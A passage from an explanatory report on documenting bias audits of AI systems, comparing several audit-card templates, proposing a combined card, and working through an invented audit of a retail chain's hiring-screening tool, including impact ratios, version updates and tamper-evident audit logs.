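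Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, whose comments help explain the gaps. Outside auditors can access proprietary models only if developers let them, so they are in a weak position to insist on publishing the terms of access. Some report writers left out details about the evaluators because they were short of time or believed the technical description was enough to show the quality of the work.

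Governance frameworks put little pressure on anyone to disclose more about audits. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 frameworks, including regulations, voluntary standards and company policies. Only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the audit process, and only two about auditors' access and resources. Those two were the EU's AI Act, taken together with a draft of its code of practice, and an international report on AI safety.

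The scoring is crude, as Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. Each framework got either 0 or 1 for each item, so a single recommendation could count as much as a detailed template. The EU got a 1 on all nine items, which is hard to reconcile with Davis and colleagues' complaint about how little guidance the Act contains. The scores for the 20 reports measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, so a tester who wrote that nobody had reviewed the evaluation, and explained why, would have earned a 2 for review.

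The sample is also old. The reports date from October 2023 to February 2025, and the frameworks include a draft of the EU's code and a US executive order that had already been repealed. The models have been replaced several times since, and the companies' reporting may have changed too. The 20 reports were chosen for their focus on frontier systems, so the averages are poor evidence about audits of hiring software. The 116 audits from New York are better evidence on hiring software, and in most of them a reader couldn't find out which job the tool was for.

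## Audit-card templates and how far each closes the gap

Several research groups have designed templates to keep testers from leaving important facts out of their reports. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), for instance, proposes a concise summary format for evaluations of general-purpose models. Four other templates are more useful for a bias audit: the audit card, the Fairness Card, the entry format of the auditing firm Eticas, and the Causal Card. Their designers were solving different problems, so an auditor who filled in any one of them could still have gaps in the four-part record.

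### The audit card

Staufer and colleagues drew up the audit card from 25 papers on evaluation and auditing, and refined it after interviewing experts. Auditors can publish it on its own or add its contents to a model card or system card. Three principles apply throughout: auditors justify their choices, state their assumptions (for example, about how a test relates to real use) and acknowledge the limits of their findings. The rest of the card covers six features.

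| Feature | What the auditors report |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise, experience with similar systems, training and background |
| What they evaluated | The system's version and components, the harms they looked for, its users and uses, and the changes that would make the findings obsolete |
| How they evaluated it | The method, why it suits the risk, and how to read the scores |
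| Access and resources | Whether they could inspect the system's inner workings or only its outputs, and the documents, computing power, time and staff they had |
| Integrity | The process for selecting them, their pay, conflicts of interest and any non-disclosure agreement |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, how to report an error, and who will see which results |

The accompanying checklist has about 70 questions, with the most important first in each section. Staufer and colleagues call it a flexible guide and don't expect every question to apply to every audit. The questions about when findings become obsolete would be especially useful for the retail chain's screening tool. The auditor could write that the results expire if the vendor retrains the model or if recruiters change how far down the ranking they read.

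The audit card does not itself link a bias to a harm, or the harm to a metric. Auditors name the harms in one part of the card and explain their method in another. The closest it comes to a link is a set of questions about how the method fits the risks and the intended use. None of the card's 70 or so questions is about differences between groups. An auditor could give "discrimination in hiring" as the harm and a BBQ score as the result, add that both concern bias, and have a complete card. Staufer and colleagues meant the format to work for any risk, including cyberattacks, and refer auditors to other guidance for the details of each kind of test.

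### The Fairness Card

Vladimirova and colleagues got opposite verdicts on one Qwen model by changing the prompts. They designed the Fairness Card as a minimum record of how someone tested a generative model for bias. The card has eight mandatory fields. Developers would publish one with a model or product, and researchers would publish one with any paper in which they claim to improve fairness.

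| Field | What the tester or developer writes |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and system | Version, type of output, date of the training data, and how the served system differs from the bare model |
| 2. Intended use and context | Target users, high-risk settings and excluded uses |
| 3. Scope and harm model | Which harms the test covers, and whose perspective defines them |
| 4. Groups and slices | The attributes tested, how the tester identified them, and which combinations the results cover |
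| 5. Test protocol | Prompts, rewordings, swapped attributes, randomness settings, number of samples and treatment of refusals |
| 6. Metrics and decision rules | The measures, the scoring method, and a pass mark fixed in advance or justified |
| 7. Mitigations and trade-offs | Steps taken to reduce bias, and any new problems they caused |
| 8. Governance and monitoring | Checks after release, and how the developer will update the card |

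Academic researchers can use a lighter version without the last two fields. Companies need the fuller one, which covers the served system.

Vladimirova and colleagues published two filled-in example cards. The first describes their Qwen experiment in enough detail that another team could repeat the test. The card gives the system prompt, the randomness settings and the rule for recognising a refusal, and the researchers released the 320 prompts and the scoring code. They flag the model if its worst slice exceeds 5% in any of the four prompt families. The model fails under that rule, and two auditors who ran all four families would probably agree.

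The card gives a weaker reason for the 5% limit, describing it as "deliberately lenient" without explaining why one flagged text in 20 would matter to anybody.

The second example is for an imaginary chatbot, ToyChat-1.0. Testers run 240 prompts ten times each, for 2,400 answers. They report a problem if refusal rates for any two groups differ by more than 10 percentage points, or if more than 5% of any group's answers contain stereotypes. In the invented results for prompts about job applicants, the worst slice has an 8% stereotype rate and the refusal gap is 12 points, with more refusals for Muslims, so both exceed the limits. A tester who discarded refusals as missing data would have missed the refusal gap.

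The example cards are less complete than the template. ToyChat's card has no section on mitigations or monitoring, although Vladimirova and colleagues consider both essential for a commercial system. Neither card identifies whose perspective defines harm. Both exclude allocational harms and rule out use in hiring, even though both tests include prompts about job applicants.

### The Eticas entry

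Eticas organises its work around individual risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* separates a risk, a harm described in general terms, from its mechanisms, the concrete ways it can come about. Each test belongs to a mechanism. The published example traces leaks of personal information from the general risk to a grade.

| Step | What it means | The privacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A general harm | A system reveals personal information |
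| Mechanism | One way the harm can come about | A model repeats personal data that someone entered earlier |
| Probe | A procedure that tries to trigger it | Testers try to extract email addresses after showing the model zero, one or three examples of such a leak |
| Metric | A number calculated from the results | The share of trials with a leak: 0%, 51% and 84% |
| Severity | A score from 0 to 5, based on fixed thresholds | 1, 4 and 5 |
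| Grade | A letter from A to E, based on the worst severity | E, marked "systemic" because two of the three severities are 3 or higher |

The model is GPT-4-0314, a very old version of GPT-4, and the figures come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark. Eticas describes the exercise as a stand-in for a live audit and uses the worst result instead of the average. A buyer who saw only the average, 45%, wouldn't know that the model leaked nothing at first and then about half the time after a single example.

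The thresholds show how a limit can reflect harm to the people affected. The highest severity starts at a 60% leak rate for data that a user entered, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised in training. Eticas argues that users have some awareness of what they typed, whereas people in the training data may have no idea that a model can reveal their details. The exact numbers are open to dispute, and Eticas itself calls them a first attempt.

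The entry also lists a third mechanism, in which one customer's data reaches another. Eticas had no test for it and left the space blank, whereas most reports omit anything that wasn't tested.

The public material on bias is much less complete. The entry on worse outcomes for protected groups lists four mechanisms, including disadvantage at the intersection of several characteristics and uneven distribution of jobs, credit and services. The retail chain's problem fits both. But Eticas, which sells audits, keeps the tests and thresholds for this entry private, as it does for almost all the others. An outsider could learn that a hiring tool got an E but not what separates an E from a D. Eticas discloses its commercial interest and argues that one complete example is enough for others to copy the method.

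The privacy example isn't based on a real deployment either. The published entry doesn't cover whose email addresses might leak or what could happen to them, because Eticas adds those details when it audits a client's system.

### The Causal Card

Measuring a gap between two groups doesn't establish its cause. If applicants with a childcare break score lower, the tool may be marking down the break itself, or something that often accompanies one, such as less recent experience in a shop. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) designed the Causal Card for claims about why a gap exists. They illustrate its six components with a public dataset on who earns more than $50,000.

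| Component | Entry in the income example |
|---|---|
| Decision context and claim | Whether race, sex, age or marital status has an identifiable causal path to income |
| Causal representation | Three diagrams of what influences what, each from a different algorithm run on the same data |
| Assumptions and omissions | No direct data on discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education and jobs |
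| Stability | Two diagrams have a path from sex to income, and the third leaves the question open; one has no path from race to income |
| Status of the claim | "Assumption-sensitive / unresolved" |
| Governance response | Don't claim that discrimination is present or absent on the strength of one diagram |

The status can be stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Zanna and colleagues say it should apply to one specific claim, but their example gives a single double label to four attributes. Separate labels would have been more informative, because the evidence about sex differs from the evidence about race.

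The final component is useful because it separates what the analysts found from what the organisation decided to do. A company might restrict a tool while the cause of a gap is unresolved, and the restriction wouldn't strengthen the evidence. Zanna and colleagues also warn against treating a failure to find unfairness as proof that a system is fair.

They have not tested the card with auditors or decision-makers. They acknowledge that it takes time and expertise, and that they have no general rule for which alternative explanations are plausible enough to include. The retail chain could often avoid the hardest part, using an algorithm to guess at causes from past data, by submitting matched applications that differ only in the childcare break and measuring the tool's response directly. It would still need to explain why fewer women than men reach the interview stage overall. Employment records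 alone can't settle that, because they don't show who had to give up work to look after children.

### The four templates compared

The table rates what each format requires. A careful auditor could always add more.

| | Audit card | Fairness Card | Eticas entry | Causal Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Yes | Yes | Partly: Eticas adds it for each client | Yes |
| Bias manifestation | No separate field | Yes: results for each slice | Yes: mechanism and probe | Partly: the gap that needs explaining |
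| Harm hypothesis | Partly: the harms the auditor looked for | Partly: types of harm, and whose view of them | Partly: a general harm | Partly: a claim about the cause of a gap |
| Metric | Yes: method and how to read scores | Yes: with a pass mark | Yes: but most thresholds are private | No |
| Link from context to bias | Partly: how the test fits the intended use | Partly: how the product differs from the model | Not in the public example | Partly: the decision and population behind the gap |
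| Link from bias to harm | No | No | Yes: in general terms | Partly: the cause of the gap, but not the resulting loss |
| Link from harm to metric | No: only general questions about method and risk | Partly: some measures suit particular types of harm | Yes: in full only for privacy | No |

None of the four templates has a "yes" for the harm hypothesis, because an auditor can complete any of them without stating who loses what and through which behaviour of the system. All four do have a place for something close to it. Eticas comes closest to a full chain, but most of that chain is private for bias.

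The templates have different strengths, which is a reason to combine them. The audit card is best at recording the auditor's position, the Fairness Card at recording the test, the Eticas entry at recording how a harm is translated into a number, and the Causal Card at recording how strong a conclusion a finding can support.

### A minimal combined card

The card below combines the four templates. It is not a published format, and nobody has tried it in an audit.

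| Field | What the auditor writes | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System | Version, settings, and how the product differs from the underlying model | Fairness Card |
| 2. Deployment context | Who uses the output, for which decision and how, and whom it affects | Audit card, Causal Card |
| 3. Bias manifestation | The behaviour to test, the group it may affect and the comparison group | Eticas entry |
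| 4. Harm hypothesis | Who loses what, how the behaviour in field 3 causes the loss in the setting in field 2, and what result would count against this | New, with elements of the Eticas entry and Causal Card |
| 5. Metric and limit | The formula, the slice and the limit, and why they suit field 4 | Fairness Card, Eticas entry |
| 6. Test protocol | Test data, prompts, reruns and treatment of refusals; a dated list of every planned test | Fairness Card |
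| 7. Results | Figures for each slice, with uncertainty and any contrary evidence | Fairness Card |
| 8. Status of the claim | Rival explanations and important assumptions; stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved | Causal Card |
| 9. Auditor | Expertise, access, time and pay, and who chose the auditor | Audit card |
| 10. Evidence | Where a reviewer can get the records, and what is missing or confidential | Audit card, Fairness Card |
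| 11. Decision | What the organisation will do, and who approved it | Causal Card |
| 12. Review and expiry | Who checked the work, and which changes would make it out of date | Audit card |

The auditor completes fields 3 to 8 separately for each suspected harm and gives each set a reference number, which keeps the entries for each harm linked. A harm without a test leaves an obvious blank in field 5, and the card has no place for a BBQ score that doesn't match any harm.

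Field 2 may take fieldwork to complete. *Context and Symmetry in Auditing* (Harvey, Moss and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit has to start from one specific use of a system, and recommends observing or interviewing the people who use it. The paper cites research on a tool for predicting reoffending that judges rarely consulted, so an audit of its scores revealed little about sentencing. In another case, audits of a child welfare tool overstated racial bias because caseworkers followed its advice selectively and reduced some of the bias. An auditor who read only the chain's written policy on the screening tool could make a similar mistake.

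Fields 1 and 5 need consistent names. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that collects published test results and found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different sources. The software maps such variants to one identifier and traces every score to a specific benchmark, subset and metric. A small audit doesn't need that software, but the version number on the card should match the one in the test files.

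A blank in field 10 could mean that the evidence doesn't exist or that it is in another document. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of documentation for models that write code, recommends recording which is the case. It also advises auditors to use a model card as a starting point for finding other documents, because some seemingly missing facts are in the sources the card refers to.

The combined card leaves out the Fairness Card's field on mitigations. If the vendor changes the tool to reduce a bias, the auditor should test the new version and issue a new card for it. The combined card also leaves out links to laws and standards, which an organisation can add when a regulator needs them.

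### Box-ticking and selective tests

A company can fill in every field without committing itself to anything. Model cards support this worry, since Rao and colleagues found almost 53,000 in which the developer had never replaced the template's prompt about risks. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that a standard form could encourage people to treat it as a formality. They reply that the Fairness Card standardises what testers disclose, not what counts as fair, so readers can see where they disagree with the tester.

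That reply depends on someone reading the card and being able to object. Such a reader can quickly check whether field 4 of the combined card includes a result that would count against the hypothesis. An entry that says only "The tool may affect some groups" fails this check. A false entry is harder to catch, and Staufer and colleagues concede that no template can verify what auditors write in it. They note that other disciplines deal with fraud through formal scrutiny and sometimes legal action.

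Selective testing is a more serious problem, because an accurate card can still report only the vendor's most flattering test. Vladimirova and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-performing slice, giving uncertainty ranges, and keeping the same prompts across versions. Fixed prompts prevent a vendor from switching to an easier test later, but they don't help if the original test was too easy.

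Eticas's rule of grading by the worst result offers some protection, since adding easy tests can't improve the grade, but leaving out hard ones still can. In the privacy example, an auditor who skipped the probe with three examples would have reported a maximum severity of 4, and one who ran only the first probe would have reported 1. When results are noisy, the rule also tends to produce worse grades from more thorough auditors, because each additional test is another chance of a bad score.

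The dated list of planned tests in field 6 addresses both problems if someone other than the vendor holds a copy. A reviewer can then see which tests are missing from the results and how many tests could have produced a false alarm.

### Cost and confidentiality

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting takes time away from the audit itself, which is hardest on small organisations and urgent evaluations. The combined card has 12 fields, six of which must be filled in for each suspected harm, so an audit of four harms would need 30 entries, some of them long. A small auditor would do better to complete the card for the most serious harm than to fill it in superficially for all four.

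Anka Reuel and colleagues argue that most reporting formats remain proposals, and that people seldom adopt forms they have to fill in by hand because the work duplicates what is already in model and system cards. Their software instead assembles records from existing sources, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Their criticism of reporting formats carries some weight, since Reuel also co-wrote *Audit Cards*.

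Software can collect only what people have published. In these results, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the typical benchmark had information for only 10.7% of the documentation fields. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out items that are seldom published, such as commitments made before a test, and harm hypotheses are also rarely published. An auditor could reasonably use software to fill in versions, settings and scores, and spend the time saved on fields 2 to 5.

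Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. Job applications contain personal data, and a vendor may not want competitors to see its system prompt. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive parts. Vladimirova and colleagues go further and want the tester to explain what it withheld and why, who had access to it, and how the omission limits the findings. They note that hiding very small groups to protect privacy can make the results less detailed. The retail chain might have only a handful of qualified applicants with childcare breaks, so a rule against publishing small numbers could remove the most important row in the table.

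In the ToyChat example, the company releases the basic prompts but identifies the rewordings only by number, so an outsider couldn't repeat the test exactly. A reviewer could still get the full set under a confidentiality agreement, and the chain could share its applications the same way.

The case for keeping thresholds secret is much weaker. Thresholds contain no personal data, and without them readers can't tell whether a good grade means a small gap or a lenient standard. Eticas has a commercial reason to withhold its thresholds, but a client that wants others to trust its grade has good reason to ask permission to publish the ones that apply.

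### False objectivity

A letter grade or a ratio looks more certain than the judgments behind it. Somebody chose the groups, the limit and the meaning of "qualified", and others might reasonably have chosen differently. Some critics therefore prefer local policies to any general standard. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that people who adapt a system to their own setting still need comparable evidence about how it behaves there. The combined card fits both views because its list of fields is fixed, but the people responsible for each deployment set the limit.

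Harvey and colleagues offer a practical method for handling contested measurements. They studied motion-capture systems, which estimate the position of a person's bones from the surface of the body. Even the length of a forearm was disputable, because it could mean the length of the unseen bone or the distance between two points on the skin. They compared the system's figures with tape measurements and treated neither as the truth. They advise accepting each measurement provisionally, working out what would follow from it, and investigating where the two conflict.

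The retail chain could do this with "qualified". It might define qualified applicants by years of continuous experience, or ask experienced managers to judge applications with the dates removed. The first definition counts against anyone who has taken a break, so it could make the gap disappear by excluding the affected women from the comparison. If the gap appears under one definition and not the other, the auditor should report both results and mark the claim as assumption-sensitive. The auditor has to plan both calculations in advance to avoid adding a second definition just to get a convenient answer.

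### Allocational harm

Vladimirova and colleagues admit that Fairness Cards do not directly solve problems of allocational harm. A company can list such harms in field 3, but the measures in field 6 cover how a model represents people, whether its answers change when the tester swaps an attribute, and whom it refuses. The chain could report all these measures for its applicant summaries without calculating an interview rate.

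The swapped-attribute test comes closest to what the chain needs. A tester could apply it to childcare breaks, but the result would show the effect on the tool's scores, not on who gets an interview.

In the combined card, the auditor writes down the loss before choosing a measure, so if field 4 records a lost interview, an interview rate is the obvious choice for field 5. This order removes one excuse for measuring only what is easy, but it doesn't supply the data. Besides its recruitment records, the chain needs a lawful way to learn which applicants took a break for childcare. If the chain kept records only of shortlisted applicants, the auditor can test how the tool scores invented applications but can't work out who lost an interview.

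## A worked audit card for a hiring tool

In this invented example, the retail chain has used its screening tool for nine months and hires an outside auditor, who fills in the combined card. All figures about the chain, its applicants and the tool are also invented.

Between January and September 2026, 2,400 men (group A) and 1,600 women (group B) applied for store-manager jobs. An applicant "advances" if a recruiter invites them to an interview. The chain regards applicants as qualified if they have run a shop team for at least three years and have no employment gap in the past five.

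| | Group A (men) | Group B (women) | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 720 of 2,400 advance (30%) | 368 of 1,600 advance (23%) | 0.77 |
| Qualified applicants | 585 of 900 (65%) | 320 of 500 (64%) | 0.98 |
| Everyone else | 135 of 1,500 (9%) | 48 of 1,100 (4.4%) | 0.48 |

### Two claims about the same applicants

"The tool shuts women out of jobs" and "the tool passes over qualified women" sound like the same complaint, but they need different metrics.

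The first claim is about every woman who applies, so the auditor compares interview rates for all applicants. The impact ratio is 0.767, and the auditor had set a limit of 0.80 before seeing the data. A standard approximation gives the 95% confidence interval:

0.767 × e^(±1.96 × SE), where SE = √(1/368 − 1/1,600 + 1/720 − 1/2,400) ≈ 0.055

The interval runs from 0.69 to 0.85. It excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between men and women. But it includes 0.80, and 16 more interviews for women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80.

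*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) has a rule that a model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the range the auditors will tolerate. Here the auditor also applies the rule in reverse, and fails the tool only if the whole interval is below 0.80. Since 0.80 falls inside the interval, the verdict on the first claim is "inconclusive". The ratio covers only interviews, so a claim about jobs would need figures on whom the chain hired.

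The second claim concerns only women who could do the job. Their interview rate is almost the same as that of qualified men, with a ratio of 0.98 and an interval from 0.91 to 1.07, so the tool passes. A summary in the format of New York City's Local Law 144 would include the 0.77 but not the 0.98.

The two results are compatible because a smaller share of the women count as qualified (31%, compared with 37.5% of the men). If the shares were equal and nothing else changed, the women's overall rate would rise from 23% to 26.7%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 7 percentage points between the groups. Almost all the rest comes from the bottom row of the table. Men who don't count as qualified are twice as likely to get an interview as women who don't, a difference that neither claim covers.

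### Who counts as qualified

The chain's definition of "qualified" rules out anyone who has recently taken a childcare break, so the auditor also asked a panel of experienced store managers to judge the applications with the dates removed. The managers agreed with the chain about everyone except 100 women, all of whom had taken a childcare break. The managers considered these women qualified, but only eight of them had advanced.

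| Qualified applicants compared | Men who advance | Women who advance | Ratio (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain's definition | 585 of 900 | 320 of 500 | 0.98 (0.91 to 1.07) | Pass |
| Managers' definition | 585 of 900 | 328 of 600 | 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92) | Inconclusive |
| Managers' definition, only women with a childcare break | 585 of 900 | 8 of 100 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.24) | Fail |

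Under the managers' definition, 37.5% of the women are qualified, the same share as the men, so the explanation that fewer women could do the job no longer holds. This definition also reveals a severe problem for one group of women.

The managers could be wrong as well. They may, for instance, have underestimated how much a store manager's work has changed in five years.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that looks for individual decisions that depended on a protected characteristic, which a group ratio can't identify. The method changes a person's protected attributes, and features closely tied to them, to those of the advantaged group and scores the person again. If the decision changes, a human should review it. Reversing such decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but didn't produce parity, because features that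 Barach had classed as merit were still correlated with group membership. Unbroken employment could be such a feature in the chain's data.

The method could still save reviewers time. On Adult, a public dataset of census records, reviewing the 5% of decisions it ranked highest found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose by group. For the chain, 5% would be 200 applications. However, the records in Adult are about income, not job applications. Barach also defines a harmed person as someone whose rejection changes in this same test, so the method was bound to do fairly well. It can also only detect the effect of features the auditor lists. If the auditor left out childcare breaks, the 100 women could go unnoticed.

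To check whether the tool was responsible, the auditor also submitted 200 test applications twice, once with a childcare break and once without. The version with the break scored lower in 164 pairs and higher in 12, and the scores were equal in 24.

### The completed card

Fields 3 to 8 below cover the women with childcare breaks. The auditor would fill in the same fields again for the claim about women in general, entering the ratio of 0.77 and the status "unresolved".

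| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Version 3.1 of the vendor's screening tool, with standard settings; it adds the vendor's instructions and a ranking to a general-purpose language model |
| 2. Deployment context | Twelve recruiters use the ranking to choose whom to interview for store-manager jobs; the auditor watched them work and saw that they rarely read past the first page |
| 3. Bias manifestation | Applications with a childcare break score lower than matching applications without one |
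| 4. Harm hypothesis | Qualified women lose interviews because the tool marks down childcare breaks and recruiters stop after the first page; equal scores in the matched pairs would count against this |
| 5. Metric and limit | Interview rate of qualified women with a break, divided by that of qualified men; limit 0.80, because the chain considers losing one interview in five serious enough to act on |
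| 6. Test protocol | All applications from January to September; two definitions of "qualified"; 200 matched pairs; plan dated October 1, with a copy held by the auditor |
| 7. Results | 8 of 100 women and 585 of 900 men advance; ratio 0.12 (0.06 to 0.24); lower scores with a break in 164 of 200 pairs; no such women exist under the chain's own definition |
| 8. Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive: it relies on the managers' judgment of who is qualified |
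| 9. Auditor | One specialist in bias testing and one in recruitment; 15 days; could submit applications but not inspect the model; chosen and paid by the chain |
| 10. Evidence | The chain keeps the applications, scores and interview lists, and reviewers can see them under a confidentiality agreement; the vendor withheld its instructions to the model |
| 11. Decision | Recruiters read every application with a childcare break until the vendor supplies a corrected version; approved by the head of recruitment on October 30 |
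| 12. Review and expiry | A second auditor checked the calculations; the findings expire if the vendor changes the tool or recruiters change how far they read, and on September 30, 2027 at the latest |

Zanna and colleagues list other options the chain has for field 11: monitoring, restricted use, and refusing to give a simple verdict on fairness. They also treat "assumption-sensitive" as a description, not a fixed threshold, so the auditor has to name the assumption as well as choose the label.

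### Deleting one field at a time

To see why each field is there, imagine the card without it.

| Deleted field | What a reviewer could no longer check |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Whether the results come from the version recruiters use now |
| 2. Deployment context | Whether a low score costs anyone an interview |
| 3. Bias manifestation | Which behaviour of the tool the matched pairs were meant to reveal |
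| 4. Harm hypothesis | Whether 0.77, 0.98 or 0.12 answers the question |
| 5. Metric and limit | Whether 0.77 is acceptable, and which groups the auditor compared |
| 6. Test protocol | Who counted as qualified, and whether the auditor chose the definition after seeing the results |
| 7. Results | How many people each ratio describes, and how uncertain it is |
| 8. Status of the claim | How much the finding depends on the managers' judgment |
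| 9. Auditor | Whether someone with a stake in the result chose the tests |
| 10. Evidence | Whether the counts are right |
| 11. Decision | Whether the chain did anything about the problem |
| 12. Review and expiry | Whether anyone checked the work, and whether it still applies |

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses similar reasoning and pairs each of nine recommended fields with a misreading it prevents. The examples come from simulated audits that used US census data to recommend one of several ways of reducing bias. When Tomar hid some or all of people's race and sex from the methods, the recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar kept all the data and reran the audit with a different random seed, it changed in 53.8% of comparisons, so the 37.3% figure is not by itself strong evidence that missing data make audits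 unreliable.

Each rerun also drew a different sample of people, so the 53.8% reflects differences between samples as well as randomness in the methods. A reader who saw only the first figure would still blame the missing data for changes that also happen when no data is missing. Tomar has not yet tested the nine fields with regulators or other audit readers.

Counts belong in field 7 because a ratio can improve without helping anyone. The chain could raise its overall impact ratio from 0.77 to 0.80 by rejecting 30 more men, without interviewing any more women. Tomar found a similar pattern, called levelling down, in a method that sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize error rates. The method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points for both the whole population and the worst-served group.

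### Identifiers and versions

The card is easier to check if each item has an identifier and a list of the items it relies on.

| Identifier | Item | Version or date | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-3.1 | Screening tool | Version 3.1 | The vendor's model and instructions |
| CTX-1 | Use for store-manager jobs | Observed in September 2026 | Interviews with recruiters |
| BIAS-1 | Lower scores after a childcare break | October 1 | CTX-1 |
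| HARM-1 | Qualified women lose interviews | October 1 | BIAS-1, CTX-1 |
| METRIC-1 | Ratio of interview rates, limit 0.80 | October 1 | HARM-1 |
| DATA-1 | 4,000 applications, with scores and outcomes | September 30 | SYS-3.1, CTX-1 |
| DATA-2 | 200 matched pairs | October 5 | BIAS-1 |
| RESULT-1 | Scores for the matched pairs | October 12 | DATA-2, SYS-3.1 |
| RESULT-2 | Interview rates and ratios | October 14 | DATA-1, METRIC-1 |

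A reviewer who doubts the ratio of 0.12 can follow the identifiers from RESULT-2 back to the applications in DATA-1. To see why the auditor calculated that ratio, the reviewer can follow METRIC-1 to HARM-1.

The data files also need protection against unnoticed changes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. In the protocol from *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, auditors store the complete dataset with a hashed list of its contents, note the model version for every observation, and send all their requests within a short period so that the model is less likely to change partway through. The chain's auditor should do the same with the matched pairs.

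The metric should stay usable when the data change. Entries in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* describe the structure of the data an audit needs rather than naming a fixed dataset. If METRIC-1 does the same, next year's auditor can apply it to next year's applications.

### A model update in November

On November 9 the vendor delivers version 3.2 and says it has fixed the problem with childcare breaks. The chain wants recruiters to return to reading only the first page. The auditor looks up every item that relies on SYS-3.1 and works through the card.

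The recruiters plan to use the ranking exactly as they did in September, so CTX-1 still applies. HARM-1 and METRIC-1 don't depend on the version either, because the same women could lose interviews in the same way, and the same ratio would show it. RESULT-1 and RESULT-2 are still true of version 3.1, but they are not evidence about version 3.2, the system now in use. The auditor keeps them, marks them as superseded, and starts a new card with the results blank.

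The auditor can then rerun the 200 pairs in a day. Suppose version 3.2 gives the application with the break a lower score in 58 pairs, a higher score in 61 and the same score in 81. The bias in the scores seems to have gone, but the auditor needs data from new applicants to check whether women are getting the interviews. The chain receives about 440 applications a month. If the overall ratio stayed at 0.77, one month's data would give an interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.06, which is too wide to be much use. The results for women with childcare breaks would be even less certain.

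Vladimirova and colleagues recommend running the same tests after every release and publishing how the results changed. They acknowledge that a card can't make audits fully reproducible if a provider changes its model without telling anyone. The vendor's tool could have that problem if it relies on a model hosted by another company, because the label "3.2" might stay the same while the scores shift. The auditor could give the chain 20 of the matched pairs to run every week. A sudden change in their scores would justify repeating the full test.

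### Tamper-evident audit trails

A reviewer needs a record of when the tool, or recruiters' use of it, changed and who approved each change. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping these records in a single chronological log. Software automatically adds technical events, such as a training run, a test or a new version going live. People add approvals, statements that they have checked something, and waivers for exceptions to the usual rules. Each entry carries identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. The chain would have to add its own identifiers for the harm and the metric.

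The log is tamper-evident because each entry includes the hash of the one before it:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Suppose the log records the limit of 0.80 on October 1, and someone changes it to 0.65 after seeing the results. This would turn the inconclusive result for all applicants into a pass. But the altered entry would produce a different hash from the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who recalculated the chain would find the mismatch.

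A person who controls the whole log could still defeat the hash chain by changing an entry and recalculating all the later hashes. Deleting the most recent entries would also leave a shorter chain that appears intact. Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with signatures or an outside timestamping service. The simplest safeguard would be to send the latest hash to the auditor every week.

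The log could also contain rules, such as one requiring a recorded approval before any new version goes live. If the head of recruitment wanted to use version 3.2 before the retest, the log would need a waiver with a name, a reason and an end date. Companies that don't want to share their logs can share signed references to particular entries, so the vendor could confirm the date of an update without revealing its instructions to the model.

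Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that this is practical, and they leave how auditors would use it to later research. They point out that a log records the order of events but not their causes. If women's interview rates rose after November 9, the log would show that version 3.2 came first, but the recruiters might have changed their habits in the same week.

*Hearsay* (2026) checked 16 frameworks for running AI agents and found none with a full tamper-evident record. Three had a partial one and the other 13 had none. If the vendor used a framework like these, it would probably have to add such a record on its own.

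### Evidence outside the model card

The developer of the underlying language model holds some of the evidence for SYS-3.1, and much of it may not be in that model's card. *ES-Trace* measured how much a reader misses by reading only the card. It covered 26 models that can write code and 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as privacy, fairness and pay. For each document and aspect, a language model answered five increasingly strict questions, from whether the document mentions the aspect to whether it contains something a reader could verify. The score, from 0 to 5, is the number of consecutive "yes" answers.

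| Average score out of 5 | Model card alone | Including the documents it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 aspects | 1.77 | 2.82 |
| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| Energy consumption | 2.58 | 3.96 |
| Working conditions | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Most of the overall increase came from documents that software can find automatically through the cards' structured data, such as a linked technical paper. Part of the increase is built into the method, because each model keeps its highest score from any document, so reading more documents can never lower the result. The scores also measure how much developers disclose, not how well they behave. Still, an auditor who read only the model card would often be wrong to conclude that the developer had never looked at fairness.

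Following references can also lead to evidence about a different model. The StarCoder2-15B card refers to a paper with emissions figures for two smaller models and a note that the 15B figure will come later. The cards for two Qwen models link to code repositories that now describe newer models. The Code Llama card gives emissions of 65 tonnes for training nine models, while the paper gives 229 tonnes for 12. Correcting mismatches like these hardly changed the averages in *ES-Trace*, but an auditor usually cares about one model. The vendor of the screening tool could make the same mistake by citing a bias test of a larger model with almost the same name. *ES-Trace* recommends recording which model and release each document describes.

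This also matters when the vendor moves to a newer model. In the study, the cards alone showed 14 large declines in disclosure between releases and 7 large improvements. With the cards' references included, there were 7 declines and 16 improvements. A shorter card for the new model wouldn't necessarily mean its developer had stopped testing for bias.

### Automated compliance checks

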